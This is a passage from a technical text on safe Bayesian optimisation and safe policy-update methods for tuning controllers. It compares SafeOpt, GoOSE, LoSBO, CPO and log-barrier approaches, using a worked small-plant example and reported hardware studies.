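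GoOSE, short for goal-oriented safe exploration, fixes this problem. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (König, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes how it uses a pessimistic set of settings that are safe with high probability, as in SafeOpt, and a larger optimistic set that adds settings that could still turn out to be safe. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser proposes a setting from the optimistic set. If the proposal is also in the pessimistic set, GoOSE runs it. Otherwise, GoOSE runs trials at safe settings near the edge of that set, starting with those closest to the proposal, until the results either certify the proposal as safe or rule it out.

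On the small plant, an optimiser with a good model of the cost would propose a gain near 1.01. GoOSE would then run the four trials in the table and would not need to try gains of 0.3 or 1.8. With a poor model, the optimiser would make poor proposals, and GoOSE could use up trials certifying settings that turn out to be useless.

König and colleagues describe two other ways of avoiding needless expansion. StageOpt expands the set first and optimises afterwards, so it is of little use if the engineer stops it early. The other method never deliberately expands the set, which worked well in its original application but can miss the best setting.

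### Noise that changes with the setting

The standard Gaussian process assumes the same noise level at every setting. On the small plant, the standard deviation of a 100-step trial is about 0.16 at the best gain, 0.33 at the incumbent and 0.85 at k = 0.3. A model with the noise fixed at 0.33 would therefore give far too much weight to a result near the lower edge of the safe range, where a mistake matters most.

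A related problem is that two settings can have the same average cost while one of them varies much more from trial to trial. König, Ozols and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, added a penalty for this to GoOSE. Their version, RaGoOSE, minimises

J(θ) + α ρ²(θ)

where ρ²(θ) is the variance of the noise at setting θ and α expresses how much the engineer dislikes variation. The variance is unknown too, so the algorithm runs each setting several times, calculates the mean and variance of the results and fits a separate Gaussian process to the variance. This multiplies the number of trials. In a test on an artificial cost function, König and colleagues used ten evaluations per setting over 200 rounds, or 2,000 evaluations per search.

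RaGoOSE corrects the choice of the best setting more than it corrects the safety check. It still assumes constant noise in the safety measurements, and its expansion step ignores the varying risk.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, derive a high-probability bound on the noise and build it into the confidence intervals used for the safety check. Their safety proof covers noise that varies between settings and heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme readings are more common than under a normal distribution. They tested the method on artificial examples and a simulated robot arm.

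### Doing without a grid

SafeOpt checks every candidate on a grid, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains with 100 values for each, which gave 10,000 combinations. At the same resolution, four gains would need 100 million combinations and six would need a trillion. Finding the expanders is the slowest part, because each check requires recalculating the model with a hypothetical result.

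The calculation normally takes place between trials, so it doesn't matter much if a trial lasts several minutes. It does matter on a fast machine. König, Krishnadas and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems*, worked with a positioning stage whose test movement takes about 2.4 seconds. They removed the grid and the search for expanders from GoOSE and relied on the starting assumptions of the Gaussian process to make the search expand. Two conditions have to hold before the first trial:

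- The pessimistic bound on the safety quantity is above the limit everywhere, so no setting counts as safe until data support it.
- The optimistic bound on the cost is at or below the lowest value that the cost could possibly take, so an untried setting always looks attractive.

The Gaussian process in the small-plant example satisfies both. Its initial mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so with β = 2 the bounds are 0 and 4. The limit is 3, and the cost can't be negative. The algorithm then runs the setting in the safe set with the lowest optimistic bound. Settings near the edge of the set have low optimistic bounds because their costs are uncertain, so the search moves outwards.

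A particle swarm, a group of search points that move towards the best values found so far, finds the next setting without listing all the candidates. In a comparison over 135 trials on the stage, its calculation time stayed roughly constant, while the older GoOSE's grew with every new result. Both found good settings at a similar speed. The simplification makes expansion of the safe set depend on how well the engineer chooses the initial assumptions.

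A controller with many parameters can also be tuned by searching along one line at a time. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) calls this approach LineBO and its safe version SafeLineBO. Searching each line is a one-dimensional problem, like tuning the small plant, however many parameters the controller has.

### Crossing a gap between safe regions

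All of these methods expand the safe set from its edge, so they cannot cross an unsafe gap. Suppose a mechanical resonance in the small plant pushed the cost above 3 for gains between 0.7 and 0.8. Starting from 0.5, SafeOpt could never get beyond 0.7. The best setting it could find would have a cost of about 1.25, although a gain of 1.01, on the other side of the gap, has a cost of 1.11.

GoSafe and its more efficient successor, GoSafeOpt, can cross such gaps because they can interrupt a trial. Widmer and colleagues describe two alternating stages. In the first, the algorithm explores the known safe region much as SafeOpt does, and also records which safe settings could take over from the states the plant passes through. When this stage finds nothing new, the algorithm tries a setting outside the safe set and monitors the plant throughout. If the plant approaches a state from which none of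 the recorded settings could keep it safe, the algorithm switches to a backup setting and marks the new one as unsafe. If the trial finishes without an intervention, the new setting joins the safe set and the first stage restarts from there.

This requires more from the plant than SafeOpt does. The algorithm must measure the plant's state, not just a final cost, often enough to act in time, and the backup must be able to recover. On the small plant with its limited actuator, the switch would have to happen well before the deviation reached 50.

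### What caution costs

Every method described here needs a safe start, and the incumbent provides one only if it stays within the limit under all the conditions that will occur during tuning. If it doesn't, König and colleagues (2021) suggest designing a conservative controller from a simple physical model. Widmer and colleagues started from gains they had roughly tuned by hand.

The limit must also be looser than the incumbent's performance. If the limit on the small plant were exactly 1.60, the incumbent would have no margin and the search could certify no other setting. Berkenkamp and colleagues make the same point about their quadrotor. An operator who will not accept any trial worse than the current controller therefore can't use SafeOpt. A limit of 2 would leave some margin, but with the same slope bound the search would need ten trials instead of four to certify gains up to about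 1.01.

In the 2021 study, König and colleagues tuned three parameters of a simulated rotary drive, ten times with GoOSE and ten times with constrained Bayesian optimisation, which allows constraint violations during the search. Both methods reached the same final cost.

| Method | Median trials to converge | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 35.5 | 0 |
| Constrained Bayesian optimisation | 18 | 5 |

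Avoiding five violations took 17.5 extra trials, or 3.5 per violation. Some of the violations involved vibration far beyond the acceptable level, so the extra trials would be worthwhile on most machines. On a test bench that can tolerate such vibration, the faster method may be better.

### Results on hardware

The quadrotor study is the oldest of the hardware studies. The vehicle had to move one metre sideways within a five-second trial, and SafeOpt tuned the gains based on the vehicle's position error and speed. The search range deliberately included gains that would certainly have caused a crash. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started at one corner of the range, with an unstable controller. SafeOpt ran its first three trials close to the initial gains, spread out towards the edge of the safe region, and then concentrated on the best area.

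*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) reports the newest test. It tuned the controller for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven rotating arm must balance upright, starting from one safe pair of parameters.

| Study | Plant | Parameters tuned | Trials | Violations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2015 | Quadrotor | 2 | 30 | 0 | Faster, smoother response |
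| König and colleagues, 2021 | Rotary drive | 3 | 250 | 0 | Good settings for five operating conditions |
| Widmer and colleagues, 2023 | Four-legged robot | 6 | 50, probably per gait | 0 | Better tracking and robustness |
| König and colleagues, 2024 | Precision stage | 4 | 135 and 300 | 0 | Better than the built-in auto-tuner |
| *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, 2026 | Furuta pendulum | 2 | 20 | 0 | Higher reward |

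The row of zeros is encouraging, but short searches can't rule out a substantial risk. If the trials were independent, a search with no violations would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate per trial of up to 14% after 20 trials, almost 10% after 30 and 1% after 300. The trials in a search are not independent, so these percentages are only a rough guide. The size of the gains is also hard to judge. For instance, the quadrotor study shows the improvement in plots of the flight path but gives no percentage.

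The rotary drive experiment had no violations when the researchers changed one of the controller's fixed gains every 50 trials and told the algorithm about each change. After the last change, the algorithm needed only 16 trials to converge, because its model could reuse what it had learned under the earlier settings. When the researchers repeated the experiment without telling the algorithm about the changes, some trials violated the limits. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe address this problem in *Event-triggered safe Bayesian optimization on quadcopters* with a version of the algorithm that detects such changes from the measurements.

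The precision stage is the most convincing case for industry because semiconductor production routinely uses such machines. König and colleagues consider even one trial with excessive vibration unacceptable there. They tuned four gains while the load and movement length changed. None of the final settings, which they compare in detail, broke the vibration limit. They describe the trials during tuning more generally, stating that the method satisfies its constraints throughout.

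In the same comparison, the researchers also tested a simpler method. They recorded 1,900 combinations of gains and operating conditions, picked the best safe gains for each condition and interpolated between them for the conditions in between. This method often broke the vibration limit. Interpolating between settings known to be safe is therefore not itself safe, and for a movement of 6 mm, between two recorded lengths, it made the stage unstable and triggered the emergency stop.

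Safe search suits particle accelerators because they have many adjustable parameters and users lose valuable time when the beam deteriorates. At the European XFEL, an X-ray laser, an optical system synchronises instruments to within femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second. *Impact of Seismic Activities on the Optical Synchronization System* (2025) describes how a main laser locks to a radio-frequency reference and sends pulses through optical fibres, while controllers stretch the fibres to keep their optical length constant. Other lasers and instruments lock to these pulses, so a badly tuned controller near the start of the chain can disturb everything after it. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (2023) lists a 2023 conference paper on a safe Bayesian optimisation algorithm for tuning this system.

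Researchers tested SafeLineBO on the Swiss free-electron laser, SwissFEL, with far more parameters than the studies in the table. Machine experts selected between 5 and 40 of the hundreds available, including magnet currents and beam positions. The researchers aimed to raise the energy of the laser pulses without letting it fall below a minimum that users need. The machine fired 25 times a second and they averaged ten shots per measurement, so each result took 0.4 seconds. With that many parameters, ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have been too slow to keep up. SafeLineBO kept to its safety constraint, but technical problems kept the researchers from using one of the monitoring systems, so the test apparently didn't cover every limit that matters in normal operation.

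## What the safety guarantee assumes and how it fails

The safety guarantee of SafeOpt and most of its successors depends on β, the number of standard deviations between the predicted cost and the pessimistic bound. If β is too small, the true cost can lie above that bound, and the search may run unsafe settings. The theoretical formula for a large enough β requires facts about the plant that engineers rarely have.

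### Five conditions

- The kernel must suit the cost function. Its length scale matters most, because a length scale that is too long makes distant settings look more alike than they are.
- The engineer must know an upper bound on the cost function's norm, a measure of how tall and how wiggly the function is.
- The engineer must know how noisy the trials are, and extreme readings must be no more common than under a normal distribution of that size.
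- The plant must not change during the search. Holzapfel and colleagues point out that wear or a change in operation breaks this assumption.
- The starting setting must really be safe. If the variance of the small plant's disturbances doubled, the incumbent's expected cost would double to 3.2, which is above the limit of 3 used in the earlier examples.

The norm is the least familiar of these. A kernel defines a family of functions, roughly those made by adding bell-shaped bumps of different heights, centred on different settings. The norm measures roughly how large the bumps must be to make a given function. In the small plant's model, a single bump of height 0.75 has a norm of 0.75. A wiggle that rises and falls by 0.75, made from two large opposing bumps placed 0.2 apart, has a norm of 1.24.

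Each function in the family differs from the initial guess by at most its norm times the initial standard deviation. The small plant's model starts with a guess of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so if the candidate gains extend to 2.05, where the cost is 14.6, the norm must be at least 12.6. On a continuous range that reaches 2.1, the cost function has no finite norm because the cost grows without limit.

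Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a version of the formula that a computer can easily evaluate:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

B is the bound on the norm, R is the standard deviation of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. K is the matrix of kernel values between the settings tried so far, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant (det) grows as data accumulate.

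After one trial of the incumbent, with the correct noise variance of 0.11 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 3.4. The formula therefore gives a β above 3.4 for any positive norm, and at least 16 for a norm of at least 12.6.

### A constant in place of the proof

In practice, almost nobody uses the formula. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm replaced the proven β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, and so lost the theoretical guarantee. In 2026, Stenger and colleagues found that most practical applications still used a constant such as 2 or 3.

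The next table shows the effect this choice can have on the small plant. It uses the same model as before and a limit of 3, after a single trial of the incumbent has returned 1.60.

| β | Gains certified after one trial | Highest true cost among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.03 to 1.03 | unbounded |
| 3 | 0.225 to 0.775 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 2.0 |
| 16 | none | – |

With β = 2, the safe set includes gains below 0.1, where the plant is unstable. The two ends of the set are equally uncertain, so a tie-break decides whether the second trial runs at 1.03, close to the best gain, or at −0.03, where the deviation grows by 13% a step. With β = 3, every certified gain is stable, but some still break the limit. β = 4 works, but the engineer could not have known that from the first trial.

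With the formula's value of 16, the search cannot start. Even the incumbent has a pessimistic bound of 6.7, and bringing that below 3 would take about 15 repeated trials there. This partly explains why people use constants instead of the formula.

The length scale matters as much as β. At β = 2, the certified distance on either side of the incumbent is proportional to the length scale, so doubling it from 0.8 to 1.6 would certify everything from −0.55 to 1.55.

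The more serious objection from Fiedler and colleagues is that they found no way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge. They examined the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, which express it in terms of frequencies, series or limits over finite sets of points. An engineer may know how quickly a valve responds or how much overshoot a process tolerates, but couldn't use these descriptions to turn either fact into a norm. Choosing a very large B to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because the search may then be unable to expand, and nobody can tell what counts as very large without knowing what norms are typical.

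### How often the substitutes fail

Fiedler and colleagues first tested whether a band of two standard deviations contains the true function everywhere. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points from each. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 27% of the data sets. This failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, so the band was far more reliable for some functions than for others.

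Leaving the band doesn't always lead to an unsafe trial, so they also ran complete searches of 20 trials each on 100 functions of one parameter, repeating the search 10,000 times for each function. The functions again had a norm of 10, and the versions with a proven β were supposed to violate the limit in at most 1% of searches.

| Version | Searches that never started | Searches with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
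|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Formula, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

Final performance is the share of the possible improvement above the safety threshold that the search achieved. The last row shows the replacement that Fiedler and colleagues propose.

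The column for the worst function matters most, because the theorem's guarantee applies to each function separately and an engineer has only one plant. With a norm bound of 2.5, more than one in eight searches on one function had a violation, even though the average violation rate was 0.86%, within the guaranteed 1%.

The correct bound led to no violations in a million searches, far below the 1% it allows. But almost a third of those searches never started, and the rest did not perform well enough to bring the average back up. An engineer who uses the proven β therefore gives up performance for much more caution than the chosen δ requires.

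A wrong length scale also caused violations. Fiedler and colleagues set it four times too long and report violations in 12.57% of all searches, and in 943 out of 10,000 (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the average can't exceed the worst case, but both are far above 1%. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale had little effect on performance.

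Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which the same kind of error, misspecified model hyperparameters such as the length scale, led to safety violations on a real autonomous racing car. The search tuned only one number, a scale factor for the accelerations that the car's planner could use, so the violations can't have come from tuning too many parameters. Stenger and colleagues report that many later studies fixed the hyperparameters before the search, usually with short length scales, but add that it isn't always clear how to choose hyperparameters for a function nobody has measured.

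### Resting safety on a slope bound

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, separates the safety check from the statistical model. It still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to try next, but the model has no say in which settings are safe. For that, the engineer supplies a slope bound L, also called a Lipschitz bound, and a bound E on the noise in a single trial. After a trial at θ, a new setting θ′ counts as safe if

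measured cost at θ + E + L · |θ′ − θ| ≤ J_max

The proof uses two bounds: the true cost at θ is at most the measured cost plus E, and moving to θ′ adds at most L times the distance. If both bounds are right, no trial can exceed the limit, whatever the kernel, the length scale or β. The guarantee is therefore certain rather than probabilistic, and the engineer can adjust the model during the search without affecting safety.

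The worked expansion on the small plant used this rule with a slope bound of 15 and no noise. Normally distributed noise has no upper bound, so suppose the engineer sets E to three standard deviations of a 100-step trial, about 1.0. After the first trial, the engineer can then certify only gains within 0.027 of the incumbent, compared with 0.093 without noise.

Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E if false alarms are a serious problem. Noise alone can push the reading for a setting just inside the limit above it, which may trigger an emergency stop. On the small plant, an E of 2.0 would leave no room for expansion, so the engineer would need longer trials to reduce the noise, which halves when trials are four times as long.

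A wrong slope bound is as dangerous as a wrong β. At the incumbent, the small plant's cost falls by 2.85 per unit of gain. An engineer might measure this slope and round it up to 3 for the bound, but the slope reaches 14.4 elsewhere in the safe region. If we again ignore noise, a bound of 3 would certify gains from 0.03 to 0.97 after the first trial, and some of those gains are unstable.

The mistake might not show immediately. If the search goes upwards first, it continues like this:

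| Trial | Gain k | True cost | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.66 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 2.04 | 12.4 | – |

The first two trials are well within the limit and give no reason to doubt the bound, but the third reaches more than four times the limit.

The LoSBO row in the experiment is of limited use to an engineer because Fiedler and colleagues calculated each slope bound from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do on a real plant. There is also no proof that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting, because SafeOpt's proof doesn't carry over. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some functions, though they didn't encounter any in their tests. The advantage of the slope bound is that engineers can debate its value, since it has physical units and a simulation can give a first estimate.

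### Tuning a car's steering

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended LoSBO to several limits and tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra that drove itself around a closed track. Each trial was one lap, at about 55 km/h on the straights. The controller had three parameters, and a setting had to satisfy two limits:

- The car must stay within 2 metres of its planned path.
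- After an artificial 1-metre position error on a straight, the car must not turn faster than 0.2 radians per second.

The second limit catches settings that follow the bends closely but oscillate on the straight, which a limit on tracking error alone could miss. The algorithm keeps a separate slope bound and noise bound for each limit and certifies a setting only if it meets both limits.

The first search on the car tuned one parameter in 15 trials and improved the performance measure by 70% over a deliberately conservative start. The second tuned all three in 13 trials, starting from a good setting found in the first, and gained another 28%. Neither search violated a limit.

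The slope bounds came from expert judgement and simulation. On the scaled parameters, the bound for path error was 4 in the first search and 10 in the second. The bound for turning rate was 1.5 in both, whereas Menn and colleagues used 3 in their simulation study. They don't explain the difference, and a reviewer should ask about it because halving the slope bound doubles the distance that the algorithm certifies.

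A communication fault also sent some wrong measurements to the algorithm during the tests. No violations occurred, and Menn and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust. But the proof covers a wrong measurement only if its error is smaller than E. A larger error that made a setting look safer than it was could have led the algorithm to certify an unsafe setting.

The simulations don't show that LoSBO is safer than SafeOpt on this car. Menn and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times, and the version of SafeOpt for several limits had no violations either. But an engineer using SafeOpt would have had no guarantee without knowing in advance that its constants were suitable. A hundred searches without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 3%.

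### Estimating the bounds and accepting mere caution

Researchers have also tried to keep SafeOpt's approach but obtain the missing constants from data. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) estimate an upper bound on the norm from the trials. They also let the bound differ between regions, so a steep part of the function doesn't force the search to be equally cautious in a flat part. They report benefits over popular safe algorithms in numerical and hardware experiments.

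Estimating the norm from data is difficult because the data come from settings that the search already considers safe. On the small plant, exact costs at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 are consistent with a norm as low as 1.5, but candidates up to 2.05 require a norm of at least 12.6. An estimate based on those three trials would have to allow for a steep rise that none of them shows. Fiedler and colleagues make the same objection to estimating a slope bound from data during a search with hard safety limits, since each measurement used for the estimate must be safe.

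Scenario-based guarantees derive the noise bound from random samples instead of assuming it. In the simplest case, an engineer collects N independent readings of the noise and uses the largest as the bound. If the noise exceeded that bound more than 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no larger reading in N samples would be at most 0.99^N. With 299 samples this chance falls below 5%, so the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 1% of future readings will exceed the bound. The 2025 work by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann on different noise models derives its noise bound from scenario theory. The approach works well when the shape of the noise is unknown, but the samples must represent the conditions under which the plant will run.

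A different reply is that the proof matters less than its critics think. Stenger and colleagues acknowledge that a constant β often invalidates the guarantee but say it may still produce useful "cautious" behaviour. The hardware studies without violations support this view. Fiedler and colleagues largely agree but object to calling this a hard safety guarantee. If an occasional violation is acceptable, as when a robot can fall over without damage, they recommend algorithms designed for that case.

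Caution of this kind is reasonable when a violation produces some scrap or forces a restart, but it isn't enough when a single violation can injure someone. An engineer also can't find a good β by trial and error on such a plant, because the errors would be the violations the method is supposed to prevent.

### Checks before the first trial

A reviewer can start by asking where each constant came from.

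| Constant | Reasonable source | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | The incumbent's records under all expected conditions | One good run |
| Length scale | Simulation or old logs, with a preference for short values | A fit to the first few trials |
| β | The formula, with the norm bound and δ stated | "2, as in earlier work" |
| Slope bound | The steepest part of the whole safe region in simulation, plus a margin | The slope at the incumbent |
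| Noise | Repeated trials at more than one setting | The sensor's data sheet alone |

Old logs can also show that a slope bound is too low. If the plant once ran at k = 0.3 with an average cost of 2.80 over many trials, the rise from 1.60 at the incumbent gives a slope of 6, which rules out a bound of 3. A bound that passes this test may still be too low, since the slope may be steeper between or beyond the logged settings.

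The next check is to run the whole search in a simulator many times with deliberately wrong constants. The reviewer might double the length scale, halve the slope bound and increase the noise, then repeat each test on several versions of the plant, including one with an extra delay. The reviewer would then look at the violation rate for the worst version. If halving a guessed constant leads to violations, the real search needs a larger margin. For each version of the plant, it takes about 300 simulated searches without a violation to show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of searches violate the limit.

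Finally, the engineer should run the incumbent repeatedly to measure the noise. This adds no exploration risk, and normal operation may already provide the data. Twenty runs give the standard deviation to within roughly 16%, or somewhat less precisely if a few runs have unusually high costs. But the small plant's trials are much noisier near the lower edge of its safe range, where a bound of three standard deviations measured at the incumbent equals only about 1.2 of the local standard deviations. The engineer should therefore use the simulator to find out how the noise grows towards the edges and set E for the noisiest setting the search could reach.

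## Limiting the size of each change

Safe Bayesian optimisation depends on constants that engineers can rarely supply. They can instead change the setting only slightly each time, because a setting close to one that works will probably work too. This usually requires less knowledge of the plant, but a small change can still do a lot of harm near the edge of the stable range.

### What clipping and trust regions bound

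Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, limits how much each update changes the policy. It measures the change by the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that TRPO must solve a constrained problem at every update, which is hard at large scale, and that PPO's clipping is a simpler substitute. Clipping is a weaker limit, though, because it discourages large changes without preventing them.

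Neither method limits the change in cost. On the small plant with exploration noise of standard deviation σ_u, changing the gain by Δk gives an average KL divergence of

(Δk)² v / (2σ_u²)

where v is the variance of the deviation x. The next table uses σ_u = 0.2 and a limit of 0.01 on the divergence. It shows the largest change that the trust region permits and what happens if the update lowers the gain by that amount.

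| Gain k | Slope of J | Largest change | Expected cost before | Expected cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.028 | 1.111 | 1.113 |
| 0.5 | −2.85 | 0.023 | 1.60 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | −12.3 | 0.017 | 2.80 | 3.03 |
| 0.2 | −50 | 0.012 | 5.28 | 5.98 |
| 0.12 | −1,250 | 0.006 | 25.3 | 35.1 |

The trust region narrows towards the edge at k = 0.1 because the deviations are larger there, so the same change in gain alters the commands more. But the cost rises much faster than the region narrows. At k = 0.3, a single permitted step crosses the limit of 3 used in the earlier examples.

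If the slope were exact, every update in the table would raise the gain and move it away from the edge. The trust region would also prevent the overshoot from k = 0.2 to 5.2 described earlier, because the largest permitted step from 0.2 would end at 0.212.

Even a limited step can go in the wrong direction. At the incumbent, k = 0.5, a slope estimated from one trial has the wrong sign about 42% of the time, even with a baseline that predicts later cost exactly. Averaging 25 trials reduces this to 17%. Eleven full steps in the wrong direction would take the plant from the incumbent past the cost limit, and the trust region wouldn't stop them because it moves with the policy. PPO's smooth progress in the Utah traffic study therefore doesn't show that each change was safe, only that the policy changed gradually.

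### Adding a safety limit to the update

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) adds a limit on a safety quantity to the trust region. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified version of the update, which chooses the parameter change Δ that maximises

gᵀΔ, subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ c_max and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here g is the estimated slope of the reward, c is the current value of the safety quantity and b is the slope of the safety quantity. The matrix H converts a parameter change into an approximate KL divergence. If the step fails a check against the estimated reward and safety quantity, a line search shortens it. If no step within the trust region meets the limit, CPO only reduces the safety quantity, without using the reward, as *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (2023) describes.

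Suppose an engineer wants to reduce wear on the small plant's actuator by minimising the mean-square command, while keeping the variance of x at or below 2.5. Lowering the gain reduces the command, so the search moves towards the edge of instability. At k = 0.5 the variance is 1.56 and its slope is −2.93. A straight-line forecast from there gives a variance of 2.5 at k = 0.18, but the true variance at that gain is 6.5. With the trust region from the table, CPO lowers the gain in small steps and corrects the forecast at each one. If its measurements were exact, it would take nine updates to reach k = 0.325, where the variance is 2.503, negligibly above the limit.

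Real measurements are much less accurate. Near this limit, the variance measured in a 100-step trial has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Once the policy reaches the limit, roughly half the measurements will be too high and half too low, so CPO alternates between retreating and pushing outwards. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports that CPO does oscillate around the limit in practice, and overshoots it by a large amount. It attributes this to noisy estimates and to the limit having no effect on the update until the policy is close to it. Its method reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies, which makes updates run more nearly parallel to the limit.

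*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced CPO, proves a bound on the worst violation after an update. An update with the full guarantee would change the policy too little to be practical, so CPO approximates it. In *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Usmanova, As and colleagues trained CPO on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. After 10 million training steps for two of the robots and 100 million for the third, CPO still exceeded the safety limit in every task.

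A common alternative, the Lagrangian method, adds a penalty for violations and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy may break the limit while the weight is still adapting.

### Steps with guaranteed improvement

If every update lowers the expected cost, no later setting will be worse than the incumbent. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) derives steps that guarantee this with a chosen probability. The idea is to bound how sharply the cost can curve. In the notation of the small plant, if L is the largest possible curvature, then

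J(k + Δ) ≤ J(k) + J′(k)Δ + (L/2)Δ²

where J′(k) is the slope. The step with the best guarantee is Δ = −J′(k)/L.

No finite L covers the whole stable range, because the curvature grows without limit towards the edges. Within the region where the cost is below 3, L = 160 is enough. The first step from the incumbent is then 0.018, which is guaranteed to lower the cost by at least 0.025 and in fact lowers it by 0.048. At this pace, the search needs about 80 updates to reach k = 0.9, even with exact slopes.

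When slopes are estimated, each update also needs a minimum number of trials, because if the possible error is larger than the slope, the method can't guarantee any improvement and the best step is zero. Suppose the engineer measures slopes with pairs of trials 0.1 either side of the current gain and requires the slope to be at least twice its standard error. About four pairs are enough at k = 0.5, but at k = 0.9, where the slope is only −0.28, it takes about 70. The whole search would take thousands of trials. The guarantee also wouldn't cover the gains used in those trials, only the current gain after each update. The original method avoids that problem by collecting its data with the current policy, whose expected cost already includes the effect of its random commands.

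### Log-barrier steps

A log-barrier method adds a penalty that grows without limit as the plant approaches a safety limit. Usmanova and colleagues minimise

B(θ) = f(θ) − η log(margin(θ))

where f is the quantity to reduce, the margin is the distance below the safety limit, and η sets the strength of the penalty. Their algorithm, LB-SGD, moves against the estimated slope of B. With several limits, each has its own penalty.

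The penalty alone doesn't make the search safe, because a long step could jump straight over the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which applies the same idea to yes-or-no judgements by people, also states that the steps must be small enough. LB-SGD therefore limits the length of each step to

α / (2|s| + √(αM))

where α is the current margin, s is the slope of the safety quantity in the direction of the step, and M bounds its curvature. This leaves at least half the margin after every step. A second cap keeps the step short where the penalty itself curves sharply.

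In the actuator example, M is about 88 within the limit. The next table compares this rule with the trust region from earlier.

| Gain k | Margin below 2.5 | Longest log-barrier step | Longest trust-region step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.063 | 0.023 |
| 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

Far from the limit of k = 0.325, the log-barrier rule allows longer steps than the trust region. At k = 0.34 it allows much shorter steps, while a full trust-region step without CPO's extra constraint would cross the limit. The log-barrier search stops near k = 0.42 with η = 0.1 and near k = 0.34 with η = 0.01, so a weaker penalty gives a better result but a smaller margin.

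The rule tolerates some error in M. The curvature at the incumbent is only 16, but setting M to that value would still keep the plant within the limit in this example, because the formula counts the slope twice. Measurement noise is a bigger problem. At k = 0.34, it takes about 95 trials of 100 steps each to show that the margin is at least two standard errors above zero.

The safety proof requires a safe starting point with some margin, known bounds on slope and curvature, and noise with few extreme values. It also requires that some direction near the boundary leads away from all the nearby limits at once. The trials that measure the slopes must be safe too, so LB-SGD draws them from a sphere of limited radius around the current setting rather than from a normal distribution.

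This safety raises the theoretical bound on the number of trials. For convex problems, the bound grows as d²/ε⁶ for d parameters and an acceptable error of ε, compared with d²/ε³ for a method that is given the limits in advance. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the first bound by a million and the second by a thousand. For non-convex problems, the bound grows as d²/ε⁷, and the search may end at a local minimum.

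On an artificial problem with four parameters and very little noise, LB-SGD needed fewer trials than either SafeOpt or LineBO. Its calculations took 0.8 seconds, compared with 213 seconds for a version of SafeOpt and 41 seconds for LineBO. Usmanova and colleagues also show that LineBO can get stuck when the best setting lies on the safety boundary, because few of the lines it might search there lead to a better safe setting.

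In the robot tasks, LB-SGD trained a policy with about 588,400 parameters. The starting policy had learned an easier version of the task, and the goal was then made smaller. A Lagrangian method broke the safety limit soon after the change, while LB-SGD stayed within it on all three robots but performed slightly worse. LB-SGD estimated slopes using a learned model of the environment, so the estimates were biased and the proof didn't strictly apply.

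Choosing the step size remains the main practical difficulty, as *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) notes. Long steps can break the limit, while very short ones may make little progress.

### Keeping an evolution strategy inside a predicted safe region

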